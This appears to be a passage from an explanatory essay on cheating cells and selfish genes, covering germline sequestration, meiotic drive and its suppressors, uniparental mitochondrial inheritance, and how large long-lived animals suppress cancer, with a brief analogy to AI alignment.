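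Some strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* reproduce only by splitting, so they have neither a single-cell stage nor a sequestered germline. Yet laboratories have kept these strains for decades, and the worms seem to function as well as those that reproduce sexually. Hardly anyone has looked for selfish cell lineages in such animals, so the absence of known cheaters is weak evidence that there are none. Asexual flatworms also carry more mitochondrial diversity than sexual ones, which gives selection more to act on.

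Corals can pass mutations that arise in their bodies to their offspring. A colony can live for centuries, and its polyps accumulate mutations as it grows. In *Inheritance of somatic mutations by animal offspring*, Vasquez Kuntz, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) studied a colony of elkhorn coral in Curaçao whose eggs had developed without sperm from another individual. This made the mutations easier to trace, because the researchers could compare 30 young corals with a single parent. They identified 268 mutations in parts of the parent coral and found 134 of them in at least one of the young.

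Some of the 134 cases are stronger evidence than others. Like most animals, a coral carries two copies of each stretch of DNA. In 47 cases, the two copies had differed in most of the parent and the mutation made them match. Self-fertilisation, which produced 28 of the 30 young, makes the copies match at about half of such sites anyway, so a young coral could have matching copies without inheriting the mutation. The 86 cases in which a new difference appeared are more convincing, but when the researchers rechecked ten sites by another method, they confirmed only two. They also found preliminary signs of inheritance in young with two parents.

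*Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal* (López-Nandam, Albright and colleagues, 2023) suggests why only some mutations reach the sperm. The team sequenced branches of another coral species and the sperm that each branch released. They made two sets of DNA readings per sample, which eliminated over 90% of the apparent mutations as likely errors. On average, 26% of the new mutations in a branch also appeared in its sperm. They infer that long-lived stem cells keep producing both body cells and germ cells, so a mutation in a stem cell can reach the sperm, but a mutation in a cell that has already become part of the body cannot. If so, corals do separate germ cells from body cells, but only late, as each new germ cell forms.

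In plants, it isn't clear that the germline separates late. The standard account, given in *How meristems shape plant architecture in cereals*, is that plants form germ cells anew from body cells in the flower. Lanfear (2018), in *Do plants have a segregated germline?*, argues that this account confuses the late appearance of recognisable germ cells with the separation of their lineage from the rest of the plant, which could have happened much earlier.

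The best evidence that plants separate a germline early comes from thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories. Researchers treated its growing tip with a dye that becomes visible only once a cell has divided. The dye soon appeared in most cells, but in a few it appeared only around the start of flowering, which suggests they had not divided until then. Lanfear considers early separation unproven but thinks most flowering plants have at least a "functional germline", a group of slowly dividing cells from which the flowers descend. Even in a long-lived tree, this lineage might divide as few as 100 times per generation. Ferns cannot separate a germline early because their growing tips have a single stem cell. Lanfear suggests settling the question by sequencing leaves and pollen from several branches of one plant. If pollen from different branches shares mutations that the leaves lack,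 the germline separated early.

Slowly dividing germ cells in plants would be evidence against the mitochondrial explanation, which predicts that plants benefit from many divisions. Lanfear adds that the mitochondrial model ignored large rearrangements in plant mitochondrial DNA and mutations in chloroplasts, which have their own genome. But slowly dividing germ cells would not strongly support the cheater explanation either. Rigid walls hold plant cells in place, so a mutant cannot spread through a plant as it might through an animal, and Buss's followers had used this to explain why plants could do without a germline. If plants do protect a germline, it is more likely to guard against ordinary mutations than against cheaters.

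### Cheaters inside the testis

Sequestration keeps body cells from contributing to the next generation, but cells within the germline can still compete with one another. This competition is often harmless. In a mouse embryo, the precursors of the germ cells multiply and many of them die. Because they are nearly identical genetically, all of them benefit if the healthiest survive. Conflict arises when a mutation helps a germ cell multiply but harms the offspring that inherit it.

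Stem cells in the human testis divide throughout adult life to produce 150 to 275 million sperm a day, which gives cheaters many opportunities to arise. When a mutation makes a stem cell multiply faster, its descendants spread along the tube they live in, and a growing share of the sperm carries the mutation. Before 2025, researchers had linked 13 genes to this process. Mutations in any of them can cause severe developmental disorders, and selection in the testis can make such a disorder up to 1,000 times more common among newborns than mutation alone would.

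Neville and colleagues searched for the effect across nearly all human genes. They analysed 81 semen samples from 57 men aged 24 to 75. Their method reads both strands of each DNA molecule, which makes it accurate enough to detect a mutation in a single sperm. They found more than 35,000 mutations in the protein-coding parts of genes.

To measure selection, the researchers compared mutations that change a protein with mutations that leave it unchanged. If neither kind affected the stem cells, both would appear in the proportions that mutation alone produces. Protein-changing substitutions were 1.07 times as common as expected, which implies that about 6.5% of them had helped a stem cell to multiply. The researchers identified 40 genes under selection, 31 of them for the first time. In nearly all of those 31, the mutations that spread were of a kind that disables the gene.

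The share of sperm with a mutation known to drive this growth rose from an estimated 0.5% at age 30 to 2.6% at age 70. The share with a mutation likely to cause disease rose from 2% to 4.5%. The mutation rate alone predicted a rise from 0.73% to 1.6%. Across the whole group, an average of 3.3% of sperm carried a likely disease mutation. The expected rate of mutation accounted for about a third of these sperm, and the known drivers for another third. The rest are still unexplained, though they may come from driver genes that nobody has identified.

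By this report's definition, a stem cell is a cheater if it carries a mutation that spreads in the testis and harms the children. About a third of the driver mutations did not meet the researchers' criteria for causing disease, so not every stem cell with a driver mutation is a cheater. The figures are for sperm rather than births, and many harmful mutations may prevent fertilisation or end a pregnancy. Most fathers are also younger than the men in the study.

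Cheating in the germline is still much rarer than it could be. In skin or the lining of the oesophagus, 30 to 50% of cells often carry a mutation that helps them multiply, compared with 1 to 3% of sperm in middle-aged and older men. Neville and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the testis has a low mutation rate and partly because its narrow tubes limit how far a mutant can spread.

A child who inherits one of these mutations carries it in every cell, so selection between people can act on its full effect. Neville and colleagues looked for signs of this selection in the DNA of about 126,000 people. Of the 31 genes in which disabling mutations were unusually common in sperm, 27 had fewer such mutations in the population than expected. In the other four, *SMAD6*, *MIB1*, *LZTR1* and *SSX1*, they were more common than expected, apparently because selection in the testis supplies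 them faster than selection among people removes them.

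## Genes that cheat within a genome

The mutations that spread in the testis do so by making stem cells multiply. Some genes cheat later, when cells divide to form sperm or eggs, and gain at the expense of the other genes in the same cell.

### Fair meiosis and how a gene breaks it

Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts one chromosome of each pair into each egg or sperm. Normally either chromosome is equally likely to be included, so if an animal carries two versions of a gene, about half its offspring inherit each version. Biologists call this Mendel's first law. Under this law, and leaving aside help to relatives, a gene can leave more copies only by helping the animal have more offspring.

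A meiotic driver is a gene that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Drivers are one kind of selfish genetic element. These elements spread even when they harm the organism. Ågren and Clark (2018) report in *Selfish genetic elements* that biologists first observed them almost a century ago but paid them little attention until 1980.

The house mouse has one of the best-studied drivers, the t haplotype, a large block of genes on chromosome 17. A male with one t chromosome and one normal one makes equal numbers of both kinds of sperm, but the t genes produce a poison that impairs the tails of the normal sperm and an antidote that protects the sperm carrying t. Four stretches of reversed DNA keep the block from breaking up, so the poison and the antidote stay together. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports laboratory crosses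 in which fathers with one copy of t passed it to 89.7% of 175 pups. Mothers with one copy passed it to 51.8% of 203 pups, which is consistent with an even chance.

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a similar driver, *Segregation Distorter* (*SD*). It kills sperm whose second chromosome contains a long run of repeated DNA, which the *SD* chromosome lacks. How it kills them is still unclear, but *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) links the killing to RNA copied from the repeats.

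### How fast a driver spreads

Suppose that a driver reaches 90% of the offspring of any parent with one copy, instead of 50%, and that it does no harm. Let p be its share of all copies of the gene in the population. With random mating, a fraction p² of animals have two copies and pass the driver to all their offspring, while a fraction 2p(1 − p) have one copy and pass it to 90%. In the next generation its share is

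p′ = p² + 1.8 p(1 − p)

If the driver starts at 1%, it reaches 10% after four generations, 45% after seven, 94% after ten and more than 99% after twelve. With fair meiosis it would stay at about 1%.

A driver can also spread while doing great harm. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, give the condition for a driver that harms its carriers equally whether they have one copy or two. It spreads if

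c < t(1 − c)

where c is the fraction of offspring that a carrier loses and t measures the bias, from 0 for fair meiosis to 1 for a driver that every offspring inherits. A 90% driver has a t of 0.8, so it spreads at any cost below about 44%. Take a cost of 40%. While the driver is rare, its numbers grow by a factor of 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08 per generation, and in this model nothing stops it until every animal has two copies. By then it has no rival left to exploit, and every animal has 40% fewer offspring than its ancestors had.

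Most drivers work in only one sex, which slows their spread. If fathers pass on a driver 90% of the time and mothers 50%, the average is 70%, and the driver spreads only if it reduces its carriers' fitness by less than about 29%. Most versions of the mouse driver t also carry mutations that kill any pup with two copies, so they cannot replace the normal chromosome, however strongly they drive. About 10% of wild house mice carry t.

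### Fly populations that ran out of females

A driver on a sex chromosome also changes the ratio of males to females. In fruit flies, as in humans, a sperm with a Y chromosome produces a son and a sperm with an X produces a daughter. A male whose Y chromosome destroyed his X-bearing sperm would therefore father only sons.

In *Experimental Population Genetics of Meiotic Drive Systems I* (1977), the geneticist Terrence Lyttle describes building an approximation of such a chromosome. He bred fly lines in which the Y was attached to a second chromosome carrying *SD*, so that the two went into the same sperm. These males fathered only sons, and so did their sons. Lyttle put them into cages with normal flies and tracked the populations.

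The driving males left two to four times as many successors as normal males, regardless of how many there were at the start. With a threefold advantage, driving males that begin as 5% of all males make up 93% after five generations. As females become scarcer, males have fewer offspring on average, but this does not slow the driver's spread because a driving male still has more sons than a normal one. Most caged populations died out within about seven generations because too few females were left.

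Something similar can happen in the wild. The paper *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites a population of another fruit fly, *Drosophila neotestacea*, that crashed in Washington State. The driver was on the X chromosome, and its carriers had only daughters.

The cages died out so regularly partly because laboratory flies had little defence. The same males did less well against flies of wild origin, some of which already carried genes that suppress *SD*. Lyttle (1981) later reported in *Experimental Population Genetics of Meiotic Drive Systems. III* that populations facing this driver normally accumulate suppressors gradually, and that the sex ratio moves back towards one to one.

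### The parliament of genes

In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh explained why suppressors should be common. A driver harms most of the other genes in the organism, which vastly outnumber it, and a mutation that stops the driver can spread if it arises in any of them. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority outvotes a small "cabal".

Suppose a male has a driver on one chromosome and a suppressor on another. Without the suppressor, 90% of his sperm would carry the driver, whichever copy of the other chromosome they contained. With it, only half do. The offspring that inherit the suppressor are therefore less likely to inherit the driver, and if the driver is harmful, they do better on average. Suppressing a driver that distorts the sex ratio has a second advantage. Every fly has one mother and one father, so when females are scarce,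 the average female has more offspring than the average male, and a male whose suppressor restores the missing daughters has more grandchildren.

Genes on different chromosomes are not kin in the way that the cells of a body are, because they have no recent common ancestor and a helpful mutation in one is no more likely to occur in the other. They benefit from the same things because they are passed on through the same offspring. If a driver halves the number of offspring, it halves the number of copies that every fairly inherited gene leaves, whatever that gene does. Hamilton's rule cannot explain this cooperation through shared descent, but fair meiosis can, because it leaves each gene no better way to multiply than through the success of the whole organism.

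The majority does not always do the work, however. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, compares suppressors on other chromosomes with suppressors close to the driver's rival, on the same chromosome. The nearby genes are few, but selection on them is usually stronger, because they go to offspring without the harmful driver. In the simplest case, with equal chromosomes, no exchange between them and no cost of suppression, suppressors are more likely to arise on other chromosomes if the number of chromosome pairs is greater than

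1 + 1/(2t)

Three pairs are enough for a strong driver with a t of 0.4 averaged over the sexes, while a weak driver with a t of 0.05 requires more than eleven. If suppression reduces fitness, the number rises further, and the genes near the driver may be the only ones that gain enough to offset that loss.

Scott and West tested the larger claim that suppression keeps organisms close to what is best for the whole. They modelled genes that multiply by distorting a trait, such as the sex ratio. A suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's offspring by less than the distortion does. If suppression reduces offspring by 1% and the distortion reduces them by 20%, the suppressor spreads. The distorter then loses its advantage, and natural selection removes it. A distorter that reduces offspring by only 0.5% is not suppressed, but it does little damage. Stronger versions tend to replace weak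 distorters until the distortion does enough harm for a suppressor to spread.

New distorters keep arising, so Scott and West also calculated the average distortion over a long period. If mutations produce distorters and suppressors at the same rate per gene, the average is roughly

θ / (1 − θ)

of the full distortion, where θ is the cabal's share of the genome. They put θ at about 0.001 for genes on the fruit fly's Y chromosome, which gain from extra sons, and at 0.04 for the genes that gain from extra daughters in human females. This gives 0.1% and 4% of the full effect. The size of the genome and the overall mutation rate cancel out, because a larger genome produces more of both kinds of mutation.

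The result depends on how readily suppressors arise relative to distorters. If suppressors arose ten times less readily, the 4% would become 42%. Scott and West expect suppressors to reduce an organism's fitness only slightly. One suppressor in the fly *Drosophila simulans* destroys a distorter's messenger RNA before the cell can make a protein from it.

### Evidence from flies

The best evidence for the model comes from X chromosomes that kill Y-bearing sperm. Scott and West report that most species with such a driver also have suppressors, on the Y and on the non-sex chromosomes. Wild populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distortion have stronger suppression. In experiments, populations of *D. simulans* and *D. mediopunctata* exposed to a driver evolved suppressors. Crosses between species can produce skewed sex ratios that neither parent species shows, because the hybrids inherit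 a driver without its suppressor.

Suppression is not always common. Lyth, Gill and Manser (2025), in *Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura*, found it in only about 13.5% of their wild-derived sample from North Africa, where the driver occurs naturally. Some drivers also last a very long time. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, the mouse t haplotype is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old. If the rest of the genome always suppressed drivers quickly, t would not have survived this long, though the harm it does to pups with two copies may have limited its spread without any suppressor.

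Scott and West exclude drivers like *SD* from their model. *SD* multiplies by killing rival sperm rather than by distorting a trait, and any other harm it does to the fly also reduces its own spread. Yet *SD* has suppressors too. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) crossed a strong *SD* chromosome with 90 inbred strains from one population in North Carolina. Without suppressors, every offspring inherits this chromosome. In crosses with 74 of the 88 strains that had a sensitive target, fewer than 90% of offspring inherited it, which the researchers take as a sign of suppression. Their abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90 strains with suppressors. Only two strains appeared to have lost the target.

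Males with *SD* and one suppressor on the X chromosome fathered 225 offspring on average, against 104 for males with *SD* alone, apparently because the suppressor rescued the sperm that *SD* would have killed. Such a gain could explain why suppressors are common and why *SD* stays below 10% in every population that researchers have sampled. But suppressors are also common in a Texas population that has no *SD*, so some may have spread for other reasons.

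### Mitochondria from one parent

Meiosis does not share out mitochondrial DNA. Without a rule governing its inheritance, a mitochondrial genome that copied itself faster than others in the cell could spread even if it supplied less energy. According to a leading explanation, inheritance from the mother alone evolved because it keeps such cheaters from spreading.

A rare mutant mitochondrion might take over any cell it shares with normal mitochondria. If both parents pass on mitochondria, all the offspring of a carrier and a normal mate inherit the mutant. When each couple leaves two offspring, one carrier becomes two, so the mutant can spread unless it cuts the number of offspring by more than half. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, a female carrier leaves two carriers and a male carrier leaves none. The average is one, so the mutant declines if it does any harm.

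Yeast allows a direct test, because it inherits mitochondria from both parents and can survive on sugar without using them for energy. Harrison, MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *Sex drives intracellular conflict in yeast*, compared populations that reproduced sexually with populations that did not. Mitochondria that could not respire quickly spread through the sexual populations but not the asexual ones. The team also tracked a small parasitic ring of DNA that harms the cell more as its copies multiply. After 22 rounds of sex, the number of copies per cell had risen by about 13, while in asexual populations it had fallen by about 5. Without sex, an element that weakens its cell cannot spread into healthier lineages.

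*Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations* (2013) found that cheaters of this kind are rare among spontaneous defects in yeast mitochondria. They nevertheless evolved when the researchers forced the yeast to outcross, even in populations repeatedly cut down to a few cells. Kashko and colleagues (2025) report in *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* that in some crosses, 99 to 100% of offspring carry the defective DNA.

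Inheriting mitochondria only from the mother does not prevent cheating within her line. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024) describes a mutant genome, missing 499 letters of DNA, in the roundworm *C. elegans*. The mutant rose to 90% of the mitochondrial DNA in the worms' cells while significantly reducing their fitness. The experiment was designed to let mutations accumulate, with very little selection between worms. In larger populations, worms with fewer mutant copies would have left more young. Like the single-cell bottleneck, inheritance from one parent confines cheaters to one line of descent, and selection between lines then has to remove them.

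Genes in the nucleus enforce the inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent. The father's genes can act while sperm form, or the mother's can act at or after fertilisation (Radzvilavicius, Lane and Pomiankowski, 2017, *Sexual conflict explains the extraordinary diversity of mechanisms regulating mitochondrial inheritance*). The variety of mechanisms suggests that this rule has evolved many times, but it is less certain that it evolved because of cheaters. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* argues that the usual theory fails when models use realistic numbers, and that the rule evolved because mixing different mitochondria in a cell is itself harmful.

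The rule also creates a conflict over the sex of offspring. Sons do not pass on mitochondria, so a mitochondrial mutation that gave its carrier more daughters at the expense of sons could spread. The X chromosome also gains from extra daughters, since a father passes his X only to them. By Scott and West's count, mitochondria and X chromosomes together hold 4% of the genes in human females, and most of the other 96% would gain from suppressing the bias.

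## Cancer suppression in large and long-lived animals

Setting germ cells aside keeps a mutant body cell out of the next generation, but the cell can still multiply until it kills the animal. Larger animals have more cells that could become cancerous, and in longer-lived animals those cells have more time to do so. Cancer could therefore limit an animal's size and lifespan unless suppression improves with size. Beren Millidge compares this kind of defence to keeping large AI minds aligned.

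### The multistage model

A cell usually needs several mutations before it becomes cancerous. One may leave a growth signal permanently on, for example, and another may disable a gene that makes damaged cells die. In 1954 Peter Armitage and Richard Doll reported that human cancer rates rise with about the sixth power of age, as we would expect if several rare events must all happen in the same cell (Balmain 2022, *Peto's paradox revisited*).

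Calabrese and Shibata (2010), in *A simple algebraic cancer equation*, derive the risk from the behaviour of single cells. Suppose that a cell becomes cancerous once k particular genes have mutated. Each gene mutates with probability u at every division, and the cell's line of descent has divided d times since the fertilised egg. The chance that one gene has escaped mutation is (1 − u)ᵈ, so the chance that it has mutated is 1 − (1 − u)ᵈ, which is close to ud while ud is small. The chance that all k genes have mutated in the same cell is then about (ud)ᵏ. If N cells are at risk, the animal's chance of cancer is roughly

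N(ud)ᵏ

The approximation is accurate when its result is well below 1. The full equation, 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − u)ᵈ)ᵏ)ᴺ, works for animals of any size.

For example, the lining of the human colon has about 15 million small pits called crypts, and a few stem cells renew each one. Calabrese and Shibata assume eight stem cells per crypt, which makes N 120 million. They set k at 6 and u at 3 in a million, and let each stem cell divide every four days. By the age of 90 a cell line has divided about 8,200 times, so ud is about 0.025. Under these assumptions, any one cell has about 1 chance in 5 billion of carrying all six mutations, and the person has a 2.5% chance of colon cancer. The actual lifetime risk in the United States is about 5%.

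*Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015) applied the same equation to an animal with a thousand times as many crypts, roughly a blue whale. The equation predicts that more than half of such whales would have colon cancer by age 50 and all of them by 80, which is implausible because blue whales can live for more than 100 years.

A whale can avoid this outcome with a much smaller drop in its mutation rate than its size suggests. N appears once in the formula, while u is raised to the k-th power, so a body 1,000 times larger keeps the same risk if the mutation rate falls by a factor of the k-th root of 1,000. That factor is about 3.2 if k is 6, 10 if k is 3, 32 if k is 2, and 1,000 if k is 1. In this model, a large body can keep its cancer risk low mainly because several separate safeguards must all fail in the same cell.

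Adding safeguards, so that cancer requires more mutations, also lowers the risk. With ud at 0.025, each extra required mutation cuts the risk about 40-fold, and Caulin and colleagues found that two extra mutations reduce the whale's lifetime risk to 1.5%. Slowing the stem cells to one division every 13 days reduces it to 2.2%. But cutting the number of stem cells to one per crypt leaves the risk at 96%, because this reduces N only eightfold.

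Long-lived animals are harder to protect from cancer than large ones, because the number of divisions, d, is also raised to the power k. If k is 6, doubling d multiplies the risk by 64.

k is inferred from how cancer rates rise with age. Calabrese and Shibata can fit the same data with five mutations and 40 stem cells per crypt. Familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that leads to colon cancer at a young age, provides some independent support for their model. People with it are born with one of the mutations in every cell, and setting k to 5 reproduces the earlier onset. Caulin and colleagues also tried a model in which stem cell lines can die out. It gave lower risks, 0.4% for people and 25% for whales, and one extra required mutation or a 2.3-fold lower mutation rate eliminated the difference.

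### Peto's paradox

The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in 1977 that cancer risk does not appear to rise across species as this reasoning predicts. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, according to *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017). *Adult stem cell activity in naked mole rats for long-term tissue maintenance* reports that colon stem cells divide about 181 times a year in mice and 50 times in people, so a human cell lineage goes through about 8 times as many divisions in a lifetime. If k is 6 and both species have the same mutation rate per division, the formula puts human risk at 1,000 × 8⁶, or more than 200 million, times that of a mouse. The two species actually get cancer at broadly similar rates.

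Within a species, larger individuals tend to get more cancer. Calabrese and Shibata cite a study in which the tallest fifth of women had 1.8 times the colon cancer risk of the shortest fifth, and larger dogs get more cancer than smaller ones. Researchers disagree about whether larger species also get more cancer, and three large studies of zoo animals have had different results.

In *Cancer risk across mammals*, Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021) used records of 110,148 adult mammals from 191 species, with post-mortem results for 11,840 of them. They counted a cancer only if the veterinary pathologist thought it had contributed to the animal's death. Doubling a species' body mass was associated with a 3% lower relative risk of dying of cancer, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

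*Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) counted every tumour that pathologists found in 16,049 dead animals of 292 species, including those that had not caused death. The share of animals with a tumour of any kind rose by 2.1 percentage points with each tenfold increase in body mass. The share with a malignant tumour rose by only about 0.7 points, and this increase was statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for the length of pregnancy. At the same body mass, species with longer pregnancies had fewer tumours.

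Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species from the Compton dataset. They modelled the number of cancers in each species, allowing for how many animals the pathologists had examined, rather than calculating the percentage of animals with cancer. Malignant tumours were significantly more common in larger species, both among birds and mammals and among amphibians and reptiles. For birds and mammals, their estimate implies that a species 1,000 times heavier has about 2.4 times as many malignant tumours, with a plausible range of about 1.2 to 4.6.

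The studies therefore differ partly in what they count. In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data with a single method and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but were slightly less likely to die of cancer. Large animals may resist lethal cancers better, it may take a larger tumour to kill them, or they may get better care in zoos. Many species in these datasets had only 20 to 40 post-mortems, too few to distinguish a true rate of 10% from zero with much confidence. When Dujon and colleagues simulated different numbers of post-mortems, the link between mass and malignancy in mammals was statistically significant in 42 of 50 runs. They consider the paradox unresolved.

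The studies also disagree about what the paradox is. Butler and colleagues take it to mean that cancer and body size are unrelated, so any increase with size refutes it. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, and Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, argue that Peto was puzzled by the absence of an enormous increase. This reading fits the multistage model better. While the risk is small, the formula predicts a thousandfold rise for a thousandfold larger body, and even a 4.6-fold rise is far short of that. Butler and colleagues themselves conclude that large birds and mammals have evolved better control of cell growth.

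Butler and colleagues' evidence is that lineages whose body size evolved quickly had fewer malignant tumours than expected for their present size. They estimate that this history reduced malignancy by 56% in Asian elephants but by only 12% in a small fruit bat. In *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026) object that the measure of how quickly size evolved counts rapid shrinking as well as rapid growth. They reanalysed the data as percentages and no longer found the link. They also argue that the Butler model adds or subtracts a fixed number of cancers however many animals the pathologists examined. This objection looks mistaken, because the model is a Poisson regression, which normally multiplies the expected number of cancers. But the link depends on the choice of method, which is a reason for caution.

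### How large animals suppress cancer

The model allows several ways to offset the added cancer risk of a larger body, and different animals appear to have used different ones. One is to accumulate mutations more slowly. For *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (2022), Cagan and colleagues sequenced 208 intestinal crypts from 16 mammal species. Cells of longer-lived species gained fewer mutations per year. Across the species, lifespan varied about 30-fold and body mass about 40,000-fold, but the number of mutations per cell at the end of life varied only about threefold.

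This explains cancer suppression in long-lived animals better than in large ones, because the mutation rate followed lifespan much more closely than body mass. But at k = 6, a threefold difference in mutations per cell changes the risk about 700-fold, so small differences could offset a large increase in body size. The pattern may not hold in every tissue. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites a study of blood stem cells in which human cells had many more mutations at the end of life than mouse cells.

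The bowhead whale, which can weigh more than 80 tonnes and live for more than 200 years, appears to rely on better DNA repair. *Evidence for improved DNA repair in long-lived bowhead whale* (Firsanov et al., 2025) reports that its cells needed fewer mutations than human cells to become cancerous, although the researchers had expected them to need more. The whale cells repaired breaks in both strands of DNA more often and more accurately, and they mutated more slowly than the cells of other mammals. One cause seems to be a protein called CIRBP, which the whale makes in large amounts. Adding the whale's version to human cells improved their repair of breaks too. In the formula's terms, the whale has a lower mutation rate (u) but does not need more mutations for cancer to develop (k), at least in the connective-tissue cells that the team tested.

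Elephants instead make damaged cells die more readily. The gene *TP53* encodes p53, a protein that responds to DNA damage by halting cell division or making the cell kill itself. Most human cancers have a mutated *TP53*. Humans have one such gene, while elephants have about 20 extra copies, nearly all of them retrogenes, which arise when a cell copies a gene's messenger RNA back into its DNA. *Potential mechanisms for cancer resistance in elephants* (Abegglen, Caulin et al., 2015) reports that about 15% of elephant white blood cells killed themselves after exposure to radiation, against 7% of those from healthy people and 3% of those from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who inherit a defective copy of *TP53* and usually develop cancer. It also estimates that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, against 11 to 25% of people.

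Sulak and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, found that elephant cells activate p53 at lower doses of damage than the cells of related species. The commentary *How elephants beat cancer* reports that this response depended on elephants' TP53 retrogenes, and that adding the retrogenes to mouse cells made those cells more sensitive too. *P53 at the start of the 21st century* describes a proposal that a retrogene's protein pairs with normal p53 and protects it from being broken down, which gives the cell a reserve to use when damage occurs.

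We cannot infer how well elephants resist cancer from their extra TP53 genes alone. One study, cited in *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*, found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants. Asian elephants have about as many copies of the gene, yet in the two datasets that Compton and colleagues cite in their 2025 reply, about 41% had a benign or malignant tumour. The malignant share was 0.4% in one dataset and 14.6% in the other. Butler and colleagues estimate that an Asian elephant has about as much malignancy as expected for an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger.

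Another defence limits how often a cell can divide. Each division shortens the telomeres, stretches of repeated DNA that protect the ends of chromosomes, and a cell stops dividing when its telomeres become too short. The enzyme telomerase can rebuild them, but Dujon and colleagues report that rodents heavier than about 10 kg repress it in their body cells. In such a rodent, a mutant lineage eventually runs out of divisions unless it also reactivates telomerase, and this extra requirement in effect adds one to k.

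The immune system, the body's clearest case of policing, can still attack cells that get past these internal barriers. Engels and colleagues (2011), in *Spectrum of cancer risk among US solid organ transplant recipients*, found cancer about twice as often in more than 175,000 transplant recipients, who take drugs that suppress the immune system, as in the general population. Many of the largest increases were in cancers linked to viruses, so part of the effect comes from poorer control of infection. The twofold rise is also much smaller than the thousandfold differences in the multistage model, which suggests that most potential cancers fail for other reasons. In bats, by contrast, Simons finds limited barriers inside each cell, and Dujon and colleagues point to strong immune systems.

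No single mechanism explains cancer suppression in all large animals. Caulin and colleagues counted tumour-suppressor genes in eight mammal genomes and found no increase with body mass. The most extreme duplication they found was 63 copies of the gene *FBXO31* in a bat that weighs 10 grams and can live for 34 years. In *Indirect genomic effects shape cancer risk across species*, Butler, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) compared over 14,000 genes in 109 species of birds and mammals. They linked changes in the proteins of 3,206 genes to tumour rates, and more than 80% of these genes were associated with lower rates. Most of the protective genes appeared to act partly or entirely through body size. The researchers inferred causes from patterns across species, so their preprint cannot show what any one gene does in a living animal.

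### What suppression costs

A body could in principle kill every slightly damaged cell, but it also needs cells to replace worn-out tissue. *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes* (Tyner et al., 2002) describes mice with a mutation that made p53 more active. About 6% of them developed tumours, compared with more than 45% of normal mice. But their median lifespan was 96 weeks instead of 118, and their bones thinned and their organs shrank early, likely because stem cells died or stopped dividing too readily to maintain the tissues.

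Stronger suppression does not always have this effect. In the same year, García-Cao and colleagues described mice bred with extra copies of normal *TP53* in *"Super p53" mice exhibit enhanced DNA damage response, are tumor resistant and age normally*. These copies kept their usual controls, so the cells responded more strongly to damage but p53 was not overactive the rest of the time. Elephants may have evolved a similar solution, since their retrogenes seem to hold p53 back until there is damage. *How elephants beat cancer* leaves open whether the extra copies carry other costs.

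The other defences have drawbacks too. People with unusually short telomeres can develop bone marrow failure and scarring of the lungs, because their stem cells lose the ability to divide. Drugs that remove the restraints on immune cells shrink some tumours, but those cells may also attack the patient's gut, skin or glands.

Because defences have biological drawbacks, a lineage may grow larger before it evolves better ones. In two examples from the model in *Towards cancer-aware life-history modelling*, doubling an animal's size without improving its defences shortened its expected life by 6% and 2%. Under the multistage formula, a whale with human-like cells would have only about a 4% risk of colon cancer by age 30, but nearly all such whales would have the disease by 80. Cancer suppression was therefore probably needed more for being both large and long-lived than for growing large at all.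 It is still unclear whether defences usually evolved before or after increases in size.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

The multistage formula treats early mutations as neutral, but many of them help a cell multiply and displace its neighbours. *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena et al., 2018) mapped such mutants in the normal oesophageal lining of nine people aged 20 to 75. Mutations in 14 cancer genes had spread, forming tens to hundreds of clones per square centimetre. In the middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80% of cells carried a mutation in the gene *NOTCH1*, and 2 to 37% carried one in *TP53*.

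According to the formula, this should raise the risk of cancer 20-fold if half the cells in a tissue already carry one of the required mutations, instead of 1 in 40. But *NOTCH1* mutations were several times more common in the normal oesophagus than in oesophageal cancers. Cells with this mutation seem to spread while still doing their job, and they may be less likely than their neighbours to become cancerous. If so, the body loses little by tolerating them, and they are hardly cheaters.

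Some of these clones may even protect the tissue. Colom and colleagues (2021), in *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours*, gave mice a chemical that causes mutations in the oesophagus. Many microscopic tumours appeared and then vanished, apparently because vigorous mutant clones in the surrounding tissue crowded them out. The experiment shows that a body can survive a great deal of competition among its cells, as long as the winning cells still work as normal tissue. It does not show that adding mutant cells would make an animal safer, because the mutagen also produced these clones.

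### Cancers that outlive their hosts

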